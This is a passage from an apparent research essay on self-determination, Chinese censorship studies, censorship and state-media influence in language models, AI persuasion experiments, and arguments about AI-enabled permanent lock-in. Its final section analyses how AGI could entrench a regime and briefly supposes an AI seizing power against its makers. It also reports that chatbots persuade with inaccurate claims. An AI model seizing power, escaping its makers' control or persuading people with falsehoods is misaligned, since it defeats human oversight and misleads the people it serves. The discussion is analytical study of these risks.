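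Wimmer and Feinstein can reply that they never assumed most people were nationalists. In their theory, a fairly small group can found a nation-state if it becomes stronger than the old regime, whether or not the population thinks of itself as a nation. *The global rise of the nation-state* (2012), a later chapter by Wimmer, says that after the first few, nation-states rarely resulted from earlier nation-building. Wimmer and Feinstein also found that wars with no nationalist aims made a nation-state more likely, which suggests they were not simply mistaking every rebellion for a national one. Tesser accepts that committed nationalists sometimes contributed a great deal and skilfully played the great powers off against one another. The two sides agree more than their language suggests about how few people in many colonies were asking for a nation-state.

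They disagree more about whether local movements or foreign governments did more to create the new states. I think the twentieth-century evidence is mixed and weakens Tesser's stronger claims. Colonial officials often made the opposite of the mistake she describes. British diplomats blamed Egypt's revolution of 1919 on religious fanaticism and Bolshevism, Belgium told its public that the Congolese were content, and France insisted for years that Algeria was French. In each case the government recognised a demand for independence only after strikes, boycotts or war. Her theory fits better where outside powers wanted to break up a rival's empire, as they often did in the Balkans.

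If Tesser is right, ideas still mattered, but foreign ministers held some of the important ones. An official who faced a tax revolt could have lowered the tax, replaced the governor or sent troops. He would consider recognising a new state only if he already believed that peoples existed as political units and that self-rule was reasonable to grant them.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

The idea of self-determination was not enough to end colonial rule. Koreans claimed independence in 1919 and stayed under Japanese rule until the United States defeated Japan. Ghadar's readers were willing to die for a free India, but most people in Punjab did not follow them and the police stopped the revolt. Movements usually succeeded when they were organised and their ruler was weak, distracted, short of allies or unwilling to do what staying required.

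An empire could lose a colony without anyone there demanding self-rule. Germany lost all its colonies by losing the First World War, but they passed to other foreign rulers, as conquered territory usually had before. War and money could explain why a particular ruler left, but a full explanation must also cover why no other empire took its place. That depends on why people had stopped accepting foreign rule and why other governments now expected an independent state. So the idea of self-determination was probably necessary for the general change from empires to independent states. No one can test this directly, because no large group of colonies after 1918 lacked the idea.

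Self-determination did not have to be popular in each new state. When Britain announced in 1968 that it would withdraw its forces from the Persian Gulf, the ruler of Abu Dhabi offered to help pay for them to stay. Britain left anyway, and in 1971 Abu Dhabi became part of the independent United Arab Emirates. According to Wimmer and Feinstein, the Soviet republics of Central Asia had no choice but to accept independence in 1991, once Russia and the other republics had left the union. Movements elsewhere had already made the nation-state the expected replacement for an empire.

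Most French West African leaders had wanted a federation with France, which would have ended colonial rule without creating eight separate countries. War and cost were pushing France to change its empire in any case, but they did not require the division into eight countries.

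## How well does Chinese censorship prevent collective action?

British censors in India banned only a small share of what Indians could read. The Chinese government has far more control. It blocks many foreign websites and makes Chinese internet companies remove posts. Researchers have collected posts before censors could remove them, written their own posts to see whether they would be censored, and given people a way around the controls. Their results are most informative about whether a censor can stop people from coordinating.

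### Why hide crowds and leave complaints alone?

A government can gain from letting people complain. When people complain about a corrupt mayor, his superiors learn whom to replace, and replacing him makes them look responsive. Strikes and uprisings are more dangerous to the government. They are forms of collective action, which works only if many people take part, and most people won't take part until they see that others have.

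The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person in a crowd a threshold, meaning the number of others who must join a riot before he will. Suppose 100 people are in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 then joins in. That makes two rioters, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

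If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins him because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot shrinks from 100 people to one.

Granovetter writes the general rule as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r, which happens when 100 people are rioting in the first crowd and when one person is rioting in the second.

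The model has no censor, but one is easy to add because people can respond only to rioters they know about. If a censor hides the first rioter from the person with threshold 1, the first crowd behaves like the second, even though no one has changed his mind. A censor who understood this would worry less about opinions than about news of people acting on them. But he could never feel safe, because he doesn't know anyone's threshold and one extra rioter can matter as much as one missing rioter. Granovetter also warns against inferring what people want from what a crowd does, since people in a quiet crowd may be waiting for someone else to start.

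### What the censors remove

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, tested whether Chinese censors follow this logic. They downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors had read them, and checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. The posts covered 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. Censors removed about 13 per cent of them, mostly within 24 hours.

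The researchers then found 87 bursts of discussion and traced each one to an event. For each burst, they subtracted the share of posts removed at other times from the share removed during the burst. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for events connected with collective action, −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. When rumours spread that the government would change the one-child policy, many people attacked the policy and the censors did nothing unusual. But they removed posts about a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province, where people wrongly believed that iodine in salt would protect them from Japanese nuclear fallout. They also removed praise on a local website for Chen Fei, an environmental activist whom the central government supported, probably because he had a record of organising people. There were two exceptions to this pattern, as the censors also removed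 a great deal of pornography and criticism of themselves.

This method could not detect posts that software had blocked before publication. To include them, King, Pan and Roberts ran an experiment for *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014), submitting 1,200 posts of their own to 100 social media sites between April and July 2013. Each account submitted one post about an event with collective action potential and one about other news. One of the two, chosen at random, praised the government and the other criticised it. The collective action events included a protest by villagers in Fujian province, who said that officials had paid them too little for land taken for a golf course. Posts about collective action were 20 to 40 percentage points less likely to survive than posts about other news. Whether a post praised or criticised the government made no clear difference.

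Two-thirds of the sites used software to hold back some posts for checking. The software relied on keywords and worked badly, catching slightly more praise than criticism, and human censors had to correct its mistakes. King and colleagues also built a Chinese website and asked the software company how to stay out of trouble. Its staff advised hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users, which implies 50,000 to 75,000 censors in private firms alone.

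The government also writes posts of its own. In 2014 a blogger leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi province with fewer than half a million people. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts 2017) identified 43,757 posts in the emails that government employees had written while posing as ordinary citizens. About 80 per cent of the posts were cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs. Almost none argued with anyone, although journalists and scholars had believed that arguing with the government's critics was what such employees did. The employees posted in bursts. Hours after news of riots in Xinjiang in 2013, the office reported hundreds of new posts on cheerful subjects such as local economic development.

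King and colleagues estimate that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year across China, and conclude that it aims to distract people from possible protests. They extrapolated the figure from patterns in one district. The government's motive is less certain than what the posts say, because the largest burst of posts came at a festival for honouring the dead, when officials might have praised martyrs anyway.

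### How free is the criticism?

Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* quotes the team's summary that Chinese people are "individually free but collectively in chains". Calling them individually free goes too far, because the team's 2013 data could not show what people were afraid to write, and the researchers did not study arrests of bloggers.

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, found another problem with the 2013 study. Many of its critical posts appeared while the government was asking the public to comment on its proposals, and officials who tolerate criticism they invited may still censor other criticism. Gueorguiev and Malesky accept a more cautious version of the original rule. Their objection is weaker against the experiment, which included critical posts on subjects where the Party was not seeking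 advice, such as the investigation of a vice-governor of Sichuan.

Censorship also depends on what is being criticized. King and colleagues' argument fits complaints about officials and policies best. In *Dilemma of Criticism*, Shao (2018) asked about 60 Chinese media professionals how they would treat examples of critical content. The participants tended to tolerate complaints about the government's performance but to block anything that questioned the Party's right to lead.

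Chinese censors would block a demand for self-determination. In September 2014 a court in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, sentenced the Uyghur economist Ilham Tohti to life in prison for separatism. He had run a website about relations between Uyghurs and the Han Chinese majority, and had asked for the autonomy that Chinese law already promised. King and colleagues found that posts about Tibet and Xinjiang could stay online when they did not concern protests. But the researchers modelled their own posts on what people were already writing, and few people in China would openly call for Uyghur independence.

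### Fear, friction and flooding

Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers, later described three methods of censorship in her book *Censored* (2018). As New Books Network's *Margaret E. Roberts, "Censored"* explains them, fear means threatening to punish people who spread or read something. Friction means making information take more time or money to reach. Flooding means publishing other material to distract or confuse people, as the employees in Zhanggong did.

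The Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, works mainly by making them inconvenient to reach. Anyone with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends internet traffic through another country, can get past it, but VPNs cost money and often stop working. Widmer (2023) compares this kind of censorship to a tax on information. Most people don't care enough about foreign news to buy a VPN and put up with its failures, so the government can save its threats for journalists and activists, who do care enough.

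One disadvantage of threats is that they reveal there is something to hide. In Farrell's *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts says that friction and flooding divert internet users without making the censorship obvious. People who do notice censorship may get used to it. PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff* summarises Zirui Yang's argument that censors make censorship seem normal by removing harmless as well as politically threatening material.

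Friction has recently become more local. In *A Wall Behind a Wall* (2025), the computer scientist Mingshi Wu and colleagues showed that Henan province had added its own firewall to the national one. At some points it blocked ten times as many websites as the national firewall, but mistakes in its design let users get round it fairly easily.

### Would people read the news if they could?

The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang studied about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities between November 2015 and April 2017, and published the results in 2019. They gave some randomly chosen students free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half of these students never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on foreign news sites.

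Chen and Yang also gave some students four months of quizzes, with rewards for answers they could find in foreign news. These students kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped. They learned about censored events, came to trust the government less and grew more pessimistic about the economy. They told their roommates a little of what they had learned. Chen and Yang calculated that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more people got free access to the uncensored internet, because few would look for political news and they would not tell many others.

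These students had little interest in foreign news until someone gave them a reason to read it, perhaps because they had grown up without it. Chinese censorship may therefore reduce people's curiosity as well as their access, and a VPN does not restore curiosity. This is the strongest evidence that a government can keep an idea from people who have the means to find it. It also suggests that the effect is reversible, since four months of small rewards changed what the students thought.

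Clumsy censorship can itself give people a reason to evade it. On 29 September 2014, while protesters were occupying streets in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, argue that people who suddenly lose something they use every day will learn how to get it back. Many Instagram users got VPNs, which also gave them access to everything else the firewall blocked. According to Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, they soon moved from pictures of pop stars to banned political websites.

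A crisis can have the same effect. Keng-Chi Chang, Hobbs, Roberts and a colleague reported in 2022 that more people in China got round the firewall during the coronavirus outbreak of early 2020, and also read about older censored subjects unrelated to the disease. Roberts argues in *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020) that people escape censorship if they know about it, have a reason to look for what is missing and have the means to find it. Most of Chen and Yang's students had the means but no reason to look. The Instagram users already had a reason, and the block made the censorship obvious to them.

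### Protests that spread anyway

Chinese people often protest despite censorship. The sociologist Sun Liping, whom King and colleagues cite, counted 180,000 "mass incidents" in 2010. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (2024), Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu used 13.2 billion posts from Weibo, a service similar to Twitter, to measure how much people in different cities shared one another's posts. They found that after a protest or strike in one city between 2009 and 2017, more protests and strikes became likely in cities with closer links to it on Weibo. Protests also spread from one cause to another, for example from corruption to pollution.

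This suggests that censors had not cut the links between protesters. In 2017 the same three economists reported finding millions of Weibo posts that discussed protests. Censors who take several hours to remove a post may be too late if thousands of people have already shared it. However, most Chinese protesters want something specific from an employer or a local official, such as unpaid wages. Social media helped such protests spread, but they did not grow into a national movement. This study can't show how much further they would have spread without censorship.

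The authorities also make protest riskier. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman used government purchase records and reports of unrest to find that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. They also found that weather that usually brings people out to protest led to less unrest where the government had bought more of the technology. Cameras don't affect what people know about whether others agree with them, but they make joining a small crowd more dangerous. This raises what Granovetter called people's thresholds, the number of others who must join before they will.

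In November 2022 censorship and surveillance failed to prevent simultaneous protests in many cities. On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people. The city had been under a coronavirus lockdown for more than three months, and many people believed that barriers had trapped the victims, though officials denied this. Crowds protested in Urumqi the next day. By 27 November people were demonstrating in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and other cities, and some in Shanghai called for President Xi Jinping and the Communist Party to step down.

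Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper. The sheets gave censors no words to search for, but people knew what they meant. People also flipped or filtered videos of the protests so that software would not recognise them, and shared them faster than censors could delete them. Li Ying, a Chinese artist living in Italy, received videos from across the country and posted them on Twitter, where people with VPNs could find them. The videos showed viewers that others had already gone into the streets.

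The subject helped too. Land seizures and unpaid wages anger people in one town or factory, but almost everyone in China had lived under the coronavirus rules. Viewers in other cities already understood the grievance and needed to know only that others were willing to act on it.

The police filled the streets within days, stopped people to search their phones for VPNs and foreign apps, and used phone location data to trace those who had attended the protests. They detained some participants for months. On 7 December the government dropped most of its coronavirus restrictions without giving up any political power. The protests probably hastened the change, but infections were already out of control in several cities and the economy was suffering.

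Since then people have continued to protest, mostly over local matters. Freedom House, an American organisation that tracks political rights, counted 1,392 protests and other acts of dissent in China in the third quarter of 2025, about 45 per cent more than a year earlier. Workers and property owners led most of them. Freedom House finds many of these events through social media, so its count leaves out events whose posts censors deleted before it saw them, and better searching could explain part of the increase.

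A protest in Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan, shows that a crowd can still form quickly despite censorship. In the summer of 2025 a video of teenagers beating a 14-year-old girl spread online, and many people thought the police had let the attackers off lightly. On 4 August a large crowd gathered outside the city government's offices. Police broke it up by force while censors removed the footage, and no wave of protests followed elsewhere.

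### The outside world

Researchers can compare posts, students and cities within China, but they cannot observe China without censorship. The Communist Party has also overseen decades of rising incomes and employs a large police force. If no national opposition movement appears, the reason could be censorship, rising incomes or the police.

We also can't learn from China how well censorship would work if there were no uncensored places left. Chen and Yang's students could read foreign news because foreign newspapers existed, some of them with Chinese editions. Li Ying could publish videos of the protests because he lived in Italy. Anticolonial movements depended on similar places, such as San Francisco, where Ghadar had its press, and Cairo, where Nasser had his radio station. Chinese censorship would probably work better if no one abroad could publish freely, but no one has been able to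 measure how much better.

There is even less evidence on whether a censor can stop people from thinking of self-rule. Uyghurs and their allies declared independent republics in parts of Xinjiang in 1933 and 1944, long before the internet, so today's censors could at most try to suppress an existing claim. The government used harsher methods in Xinjiang than friction and distraction. After deadly riots in Urumqi in July 2009, it cut off most of the region's internet access for ten months. From 2017 it detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps, probably around a million people, some of them because they had used a VPN or contacted relatives abroad.

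## How far can AI systems now shape what people read and believe?

Chinese censors have mostly worked by hiding what people write to one another. Millions of people now also ask chatbots questions. Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to compose answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about Tibetan history gets a single answer and can't easily see what it leaves out, whereas a web search would give them several pages to compare.

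### Where someone can steer an answer

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. A view that appears often in this text is likely to appear in the model's answers, and an event may be missing from them if censors have removed mentions of it from the web. In later training, people rate sample answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. This usually makes the model more helpful, but it can also teach it to avoid a subject. Once the model is in use, separate software can block a question or delete an answer. Search engines and social media also use programs to rank what people see, and these can put an unwelcome post so low that almost nobody will scroll to it.

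The Chinese government regulates all of these stages. As Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), rules issued in 2023 forbid AI services to produce content "inciting separatism or undermining national unity". This ban would cover a Uyghur or Tibetan claim to self-determination. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering such a service to the public.

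*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes the national standard that sets numerical limits for applying these rules. Developers must discard any source of training text in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal or undesirable". In tests, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of forbidden questions but fewer than 5 per cent of permitted ones. One official set of test questions classifies "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values. The limit on unnecessary refusals gives companies a reason to censor narrowly, and users who get good answers on other topics have less reason to suspect the model.

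### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Jennifer Pan had earlier measured Chinese social media censorship with Gary King and Margaret Roberts. For the new study, she and Xu Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from events that censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese.

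| Model | Country | Year | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60% | about 8% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | about 36% | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% | about 8% |
| Three GPT and two Llama 2 models | United States | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (GPT only) |

Unlike a refusal, a false answer doesn't let users know that there is something to look for elsewhere. One Chinese model, for example, described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Some errors may come from gaps in a model's knowledge rather than censorship, since the American models also made them.

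Pan and Xu checked whether Chinese training text could explain the refusals. Models generally refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering questions about China. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model tested in a version that predated the 2023 rules. These results are consistent with government pressure, but Pan and Xu warn that their study does not establish cause. For example, ChatGLM came out of a university, and its makers may have had different aims.

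Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, and developers have since replaced all four. In 2025, Ryan and colleagues tested newer ones by asking them to describe 200 images, many politically sensitive, such as photographs of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The Chinese models refused or left out sensitive details more often than the American ones, and Alibaba's Qwen showed the strongest signs of censorship. Some Chinese models refused even when the researchers reached them through American companies' servers, which suggests that the developers had trained them to refuse rather than relying only on filters. OpenAI's ChatGPT also toned down some answers.

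### State media in the training data

A government can also influence models it does not regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models* (2026), searched a public collection of training text for passages that matched articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded state media's own websites would still keep most of them.

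American companies do not publish their training data, but they seem to have trained their models on the same state-media material. Given the first ten words of a typical state-media phrase, the models produced the next ten correctly in 3 to almost 10 per cent of cases.

Waight and colleagues tested how such text affects a model by further training Llama 2, an American model originally trained on little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 government-scripted news articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect in the same direction. The original model described China as an autocratic country, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it described China as a democracy.

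The researchers then asked GPT-3.5, a commercial model, the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants compared the answers in a single language, without labels, and judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose that answer about half the time, as one would expect by chance.

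Finally, Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of its language's speakers. Where the press was less free, commercial models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and the researchers used language models to judge the answers, some of which those same models had written. The experiment with Llama 2 is better evidence of cause, but no one outside the companies knows how closely it resembles the way they train their own models.

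The researchers suspect that state media influence models most in languages that are rare in the training data and spoken mainly in one country. If so, a government that controls almost everything published in a small language could greatly influence what models write in it, even without trying to. The comparison did not cover Tibetan or Uyghur because China was not among the 37 countries.

### How Chinese firms and agencies use AI

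In 2013 human censors still had to correct the software that Chinese websites used to hold back posts. Ryan and colleagues say that AI now performs "much of the work" of online censorship, but they do not measure its share. They rely largely on companies' descriptions of their own products, and companies have a reason to exaggerate.

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, says its system checks posts as they appear and gives users risk scores based on their behaviour. The company also offers to monitor group chats and announcements inside workplaces. Baidu sells software that screens everything first and sends doubtful cases to human reviewers. Smaller firms offer to watch public opinion for government clients and warn them when a subject begins to attract attention. Such warnings could help officials act before a crowd forms, but the report has no independent measurement of how often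 they are right.

There is better evidence that firms still need human censors. Ryan and colleagues examined 100 job advertisements from 2025. The most common salary was between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan (about 420 to 840 US dollars) a month. Employers wanted "political acumen" and the ability to spot subjects that were about to become popular. Censors also had to report the software's mistakes so that engineers could improve it. Some advertisements asked for Uyghur or Tibetan, languages that Chinese commercial models handle poorly.

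The government is paying researchers to close that gap. In 2023 the education ministry established a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. On its website, the laboratory says it wants to build a platform for the "prevention and control" of public opinion. Ryan and colleagues infer from such projects that the state is building the ability to monitor and shape discussion in these languages. That seems right, but they do not show a finished system in use or say how accurate one would be.

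### How well a chatbot persuades

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 paid participants. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Participants did not know whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

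AI moved people about 13 points towards the position it argued for, compared with the control group. Ordinary people moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite competitive debaters 8.3. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves, and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

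AI's advantage seems to come from how fast it can write. It sent nearly 300 words at a time almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its conversations also contained fewer factual claims, about 12 instead of 37. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was wrong. Someone could therefore use AI to spread falsehoods and still be convincing.

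The fourth experiment compared AI with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. Each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. People who had talked to AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. To keep people's support, a persuader would probably have to talk to them repeatedly, but the researchers did not test whether repeated conversations would make the effect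 last or grow.

### How much the ranking of posts matters

The ranking of posts in social media feeds affects people who would never spend 14 minutes debating policy with a chatbot. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram replaced the usual ranking with chronological order, or showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, and found no effect on political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter (4,965 of them, according to Nature Asia), to either the usual ranking or chronological order for seven weeks.

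X users who switched from a chronological feed to the platform's algorithmic feed became more conservative on some current issues. According to Gauthier and colleagues, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching in the other direction changed little.

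The ranking had led people to follow conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues found that people kept following those activists after it was switched off. An experiment that only turns a ranking off may therefore miss the influence the ranking has already had. The ranking had no detectable effect on which party people supported. The evidence that its other effects last is that people changed little during seven weeks without it, rather than a survey months later.

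*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. It tested five ways of ranking posts, most of which aimed to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, compared with 2.1 degrees in an earlier ten-day experiment on X.

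One of the five rankings added articles from reliable news organisations, but Stray and colleagues found no change across the five in how much people knew about the news. The extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the usual rankings on their phones.

### One person or a whole population

In all these experiments, the researchers changed the information that participants received but not what the people around them received. A person with an altered feed could still hear the news from a friend or on television, which may have weakened the effect. Stray and colleagues expect that a ranking would have a larger effect if a platform applied it to everyone, partly because people would then write different posts, but they did not test this.

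The persuasion experiments also began by telling participants which position they would discuss, so they measured how far an argument could change support for an idea people had already encountered. A ruler trying to prevent a claim to self-rule would want people never to encounter the idea. The studies of Chinese models and state media recorded what the models wrote but did not follow readers to see what they failed to learn. To find out whether AI could keep a whole population from learning of a political idea, researchers would have to compare entire communities over many years, including what people told one another offline, and none of these studies did so.

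## Could an AI that curates information stop such ideas from forming or spreading?

The claim that AI could prevent demands for self-rule has to rest on reasoning and history, because no one can run an experiment on a whole society for decades. The best-known arguments are about a related question: how a regime could use AI to stay in power indefinitely. They deal mostly with armies, succession and foreign rivals, and much less with what the regime's subjects are able to think.

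### The lock-in argument

Lock-in means that nobody can, or nobody will, change a political order or set of values for a very long time. The economist Bryan Caplan examined how this could happen in a 2008 book chapter on totalitarianism. In extracts he published on Econlib (2005), he asks whether the main totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or just unlucky. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, China changed course after Mao, and Hitler lost a war. Caplan thinks a regime survives if it can find successors who still believe in it. It could shield future leaders from foreign influence, but it would then fall behind its rivals, unless it were a world government and had none. On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, and admitted that this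 involved guesswork.

The philosopher Toby Ord calls such an outcome an "unrecoverable dystopia", which he describes in *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) as a world "with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". According to the EA Forum, he distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants, those that only some people want, and those that most of their inhabitants want. Colonial rule was closest to the second kind, which he calls enforced.

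*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) explains in detail how a regime could make itself permanent. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The regime would train an AGI to pursue its goals and store exact copies in many places, so that no accident could destroy or alter them all. The copies in use would have to learn about a changing world, which might shift their goals, so the regime would regularly start up an untouched copy to check their decisions. The philosopher William MacAskill, who restates the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this check to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution.

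Finnveden and colleagues argue that such a regime could last for millions of years if it also had undisputed military and economic dominance, but they don't claim that this is likely. They are more confident that an AGI's goals could be stored than that anyone could make it loyal and keep it loyal.

They also doubt that the regime would need to suppress ideas. If loyal machines did all the essential work, people could believe what they liked without threatening the regime. The most careful version of the lock-in argument therefore gives little reason to think AI would stop people from wanting self-rule, but it implies that wanting it would no longer help them achieve it.

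### Human rulers with AI, or an AI that rules

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, which limits them, and that AI could remove this limit. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex asked the censorship researchers Margaret Roberts and Jennifer Pan about this. Roberts agreed that having to recruit, train and monitor human watchers had held governments back. But rulers who use AI can still quarrel over who controls the system, die, or decide that ruling others is no longer worth the trouble, as many French and British leaders did.

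An AI that enforced a fixed constitution, with no human able to amend it, would not have these weaknesses. MacAskill expects that an AI that seized power against its makers' wishes would probably build its own civilisation. Colonial history is a poor guide to how such an AI would treat people, because colonial rulers wanted labour and taxes from their subjects, and the AI might want nothing from them. What follows is about human rulers, or an AI they have set up to rule for them.

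### Five premises

None of these writers lists what an AI would need in order to suppress the idea of self-rule by curation, that is, by choosing, ranking, rewriting or withholding what people see. A strong version of the case needs five premises:

1. The curator monitors every channel through which people communicate.
2. It recognises a claim to self-rule in any wording.
3. The rulers no longer need educated subjects as clerks, censors and soldiers.
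4. No free territory or rival power remains outside.
5. The system keeps its purpose over generations.

The judgements below on whether AI would make each premise true are inferences from the colonial record and from present-day research.

Past empires could not monitor every channel because no official was in the room when people sang, gossiped or read a newspaper aloud. Cost was a large part of the problem, and AI would reduce it. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about 10 dollars an hour in 2022. At that price, assigning a machine to watch one person day and night would cost 87,600 dollars a year, or 876 billion dollars for a country of ten million. The price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade, and a hundredfold fall would cut the cost to 876 dollars per person a year. Someone would still have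 to put a microphone in every kitchen and field. Chinese platforms already scan text, photos and videos in real time, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), but they can scan only what people put online. To monitor people offline, the Communist Party relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations, according to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*.

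Recognising the idea is also hard. British prosecutors in Bengal had to argue over whether a goddess in a song stood for India. An AI could read every song and would probably catch most such allusions. It would do worse with a sign that people had only just started to use, like the blank sheets of paper in China in 2022. People can also work out their own claim to self-rule from material that doesn't mention it. Simon Kimbangu's followers drew on the Bible, and Ho Chi Minh drew on the American declaration of independence. To remove every possible source, a curator would have to censor much of religion, law and the history of every independent country, including the ruler's own.

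A cautious censor would also catch too many harmless people. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that any system that predicts dissent needs a cut-off for flagging people. With a low cut-off, the state punishes loyal people and creates new grievances, while a high one lets real opponents through. Truex gives an example in which one person in a hundred is a dissident and the system wrongly flags five to ten others. Even if it also catches the dissident, 83 to 91 per cent of the people it flags are innocent. Better AI would make fewer mistakes, which Roberts thinks could strengthen surveillance by reducing the backlash. Pan notes that Chinese officials already accept many false alarms to avoid missing anyone.

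AI would make the most difference by reducing rulers' need for educated subjects. Colonial governments trained many of their own opponents because they needed educated workers, and an AGI could by definition do that work. Boycotts and mutinies would then lose most of their force, because the government would not depend on the people taking part. A ruler who no longer needed to educate anyone would face fewer lawyers and journalists, but could still face revolts led by prophets. The followers of the Mahdi in Sudan and the Maji Maji fighters in East Africa had little or no European schooling.

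Curation cannot remove free territory and rival powers, which did more than anything else to defeat colonial censors. To remove them, someone would have to conquer the outside world or make an agreement with it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military powers would agree to set up the dominant regime. MacAskill thinks that very fast progress in AI would probably leave one country or alliance far ahead of the rest. He also considers a world where defence is so much easier than attack that no state can conquer another. That would have protected Japan's rule in Korea from the United States, but Nasser's radio broadcasts would still have reached Algeria.

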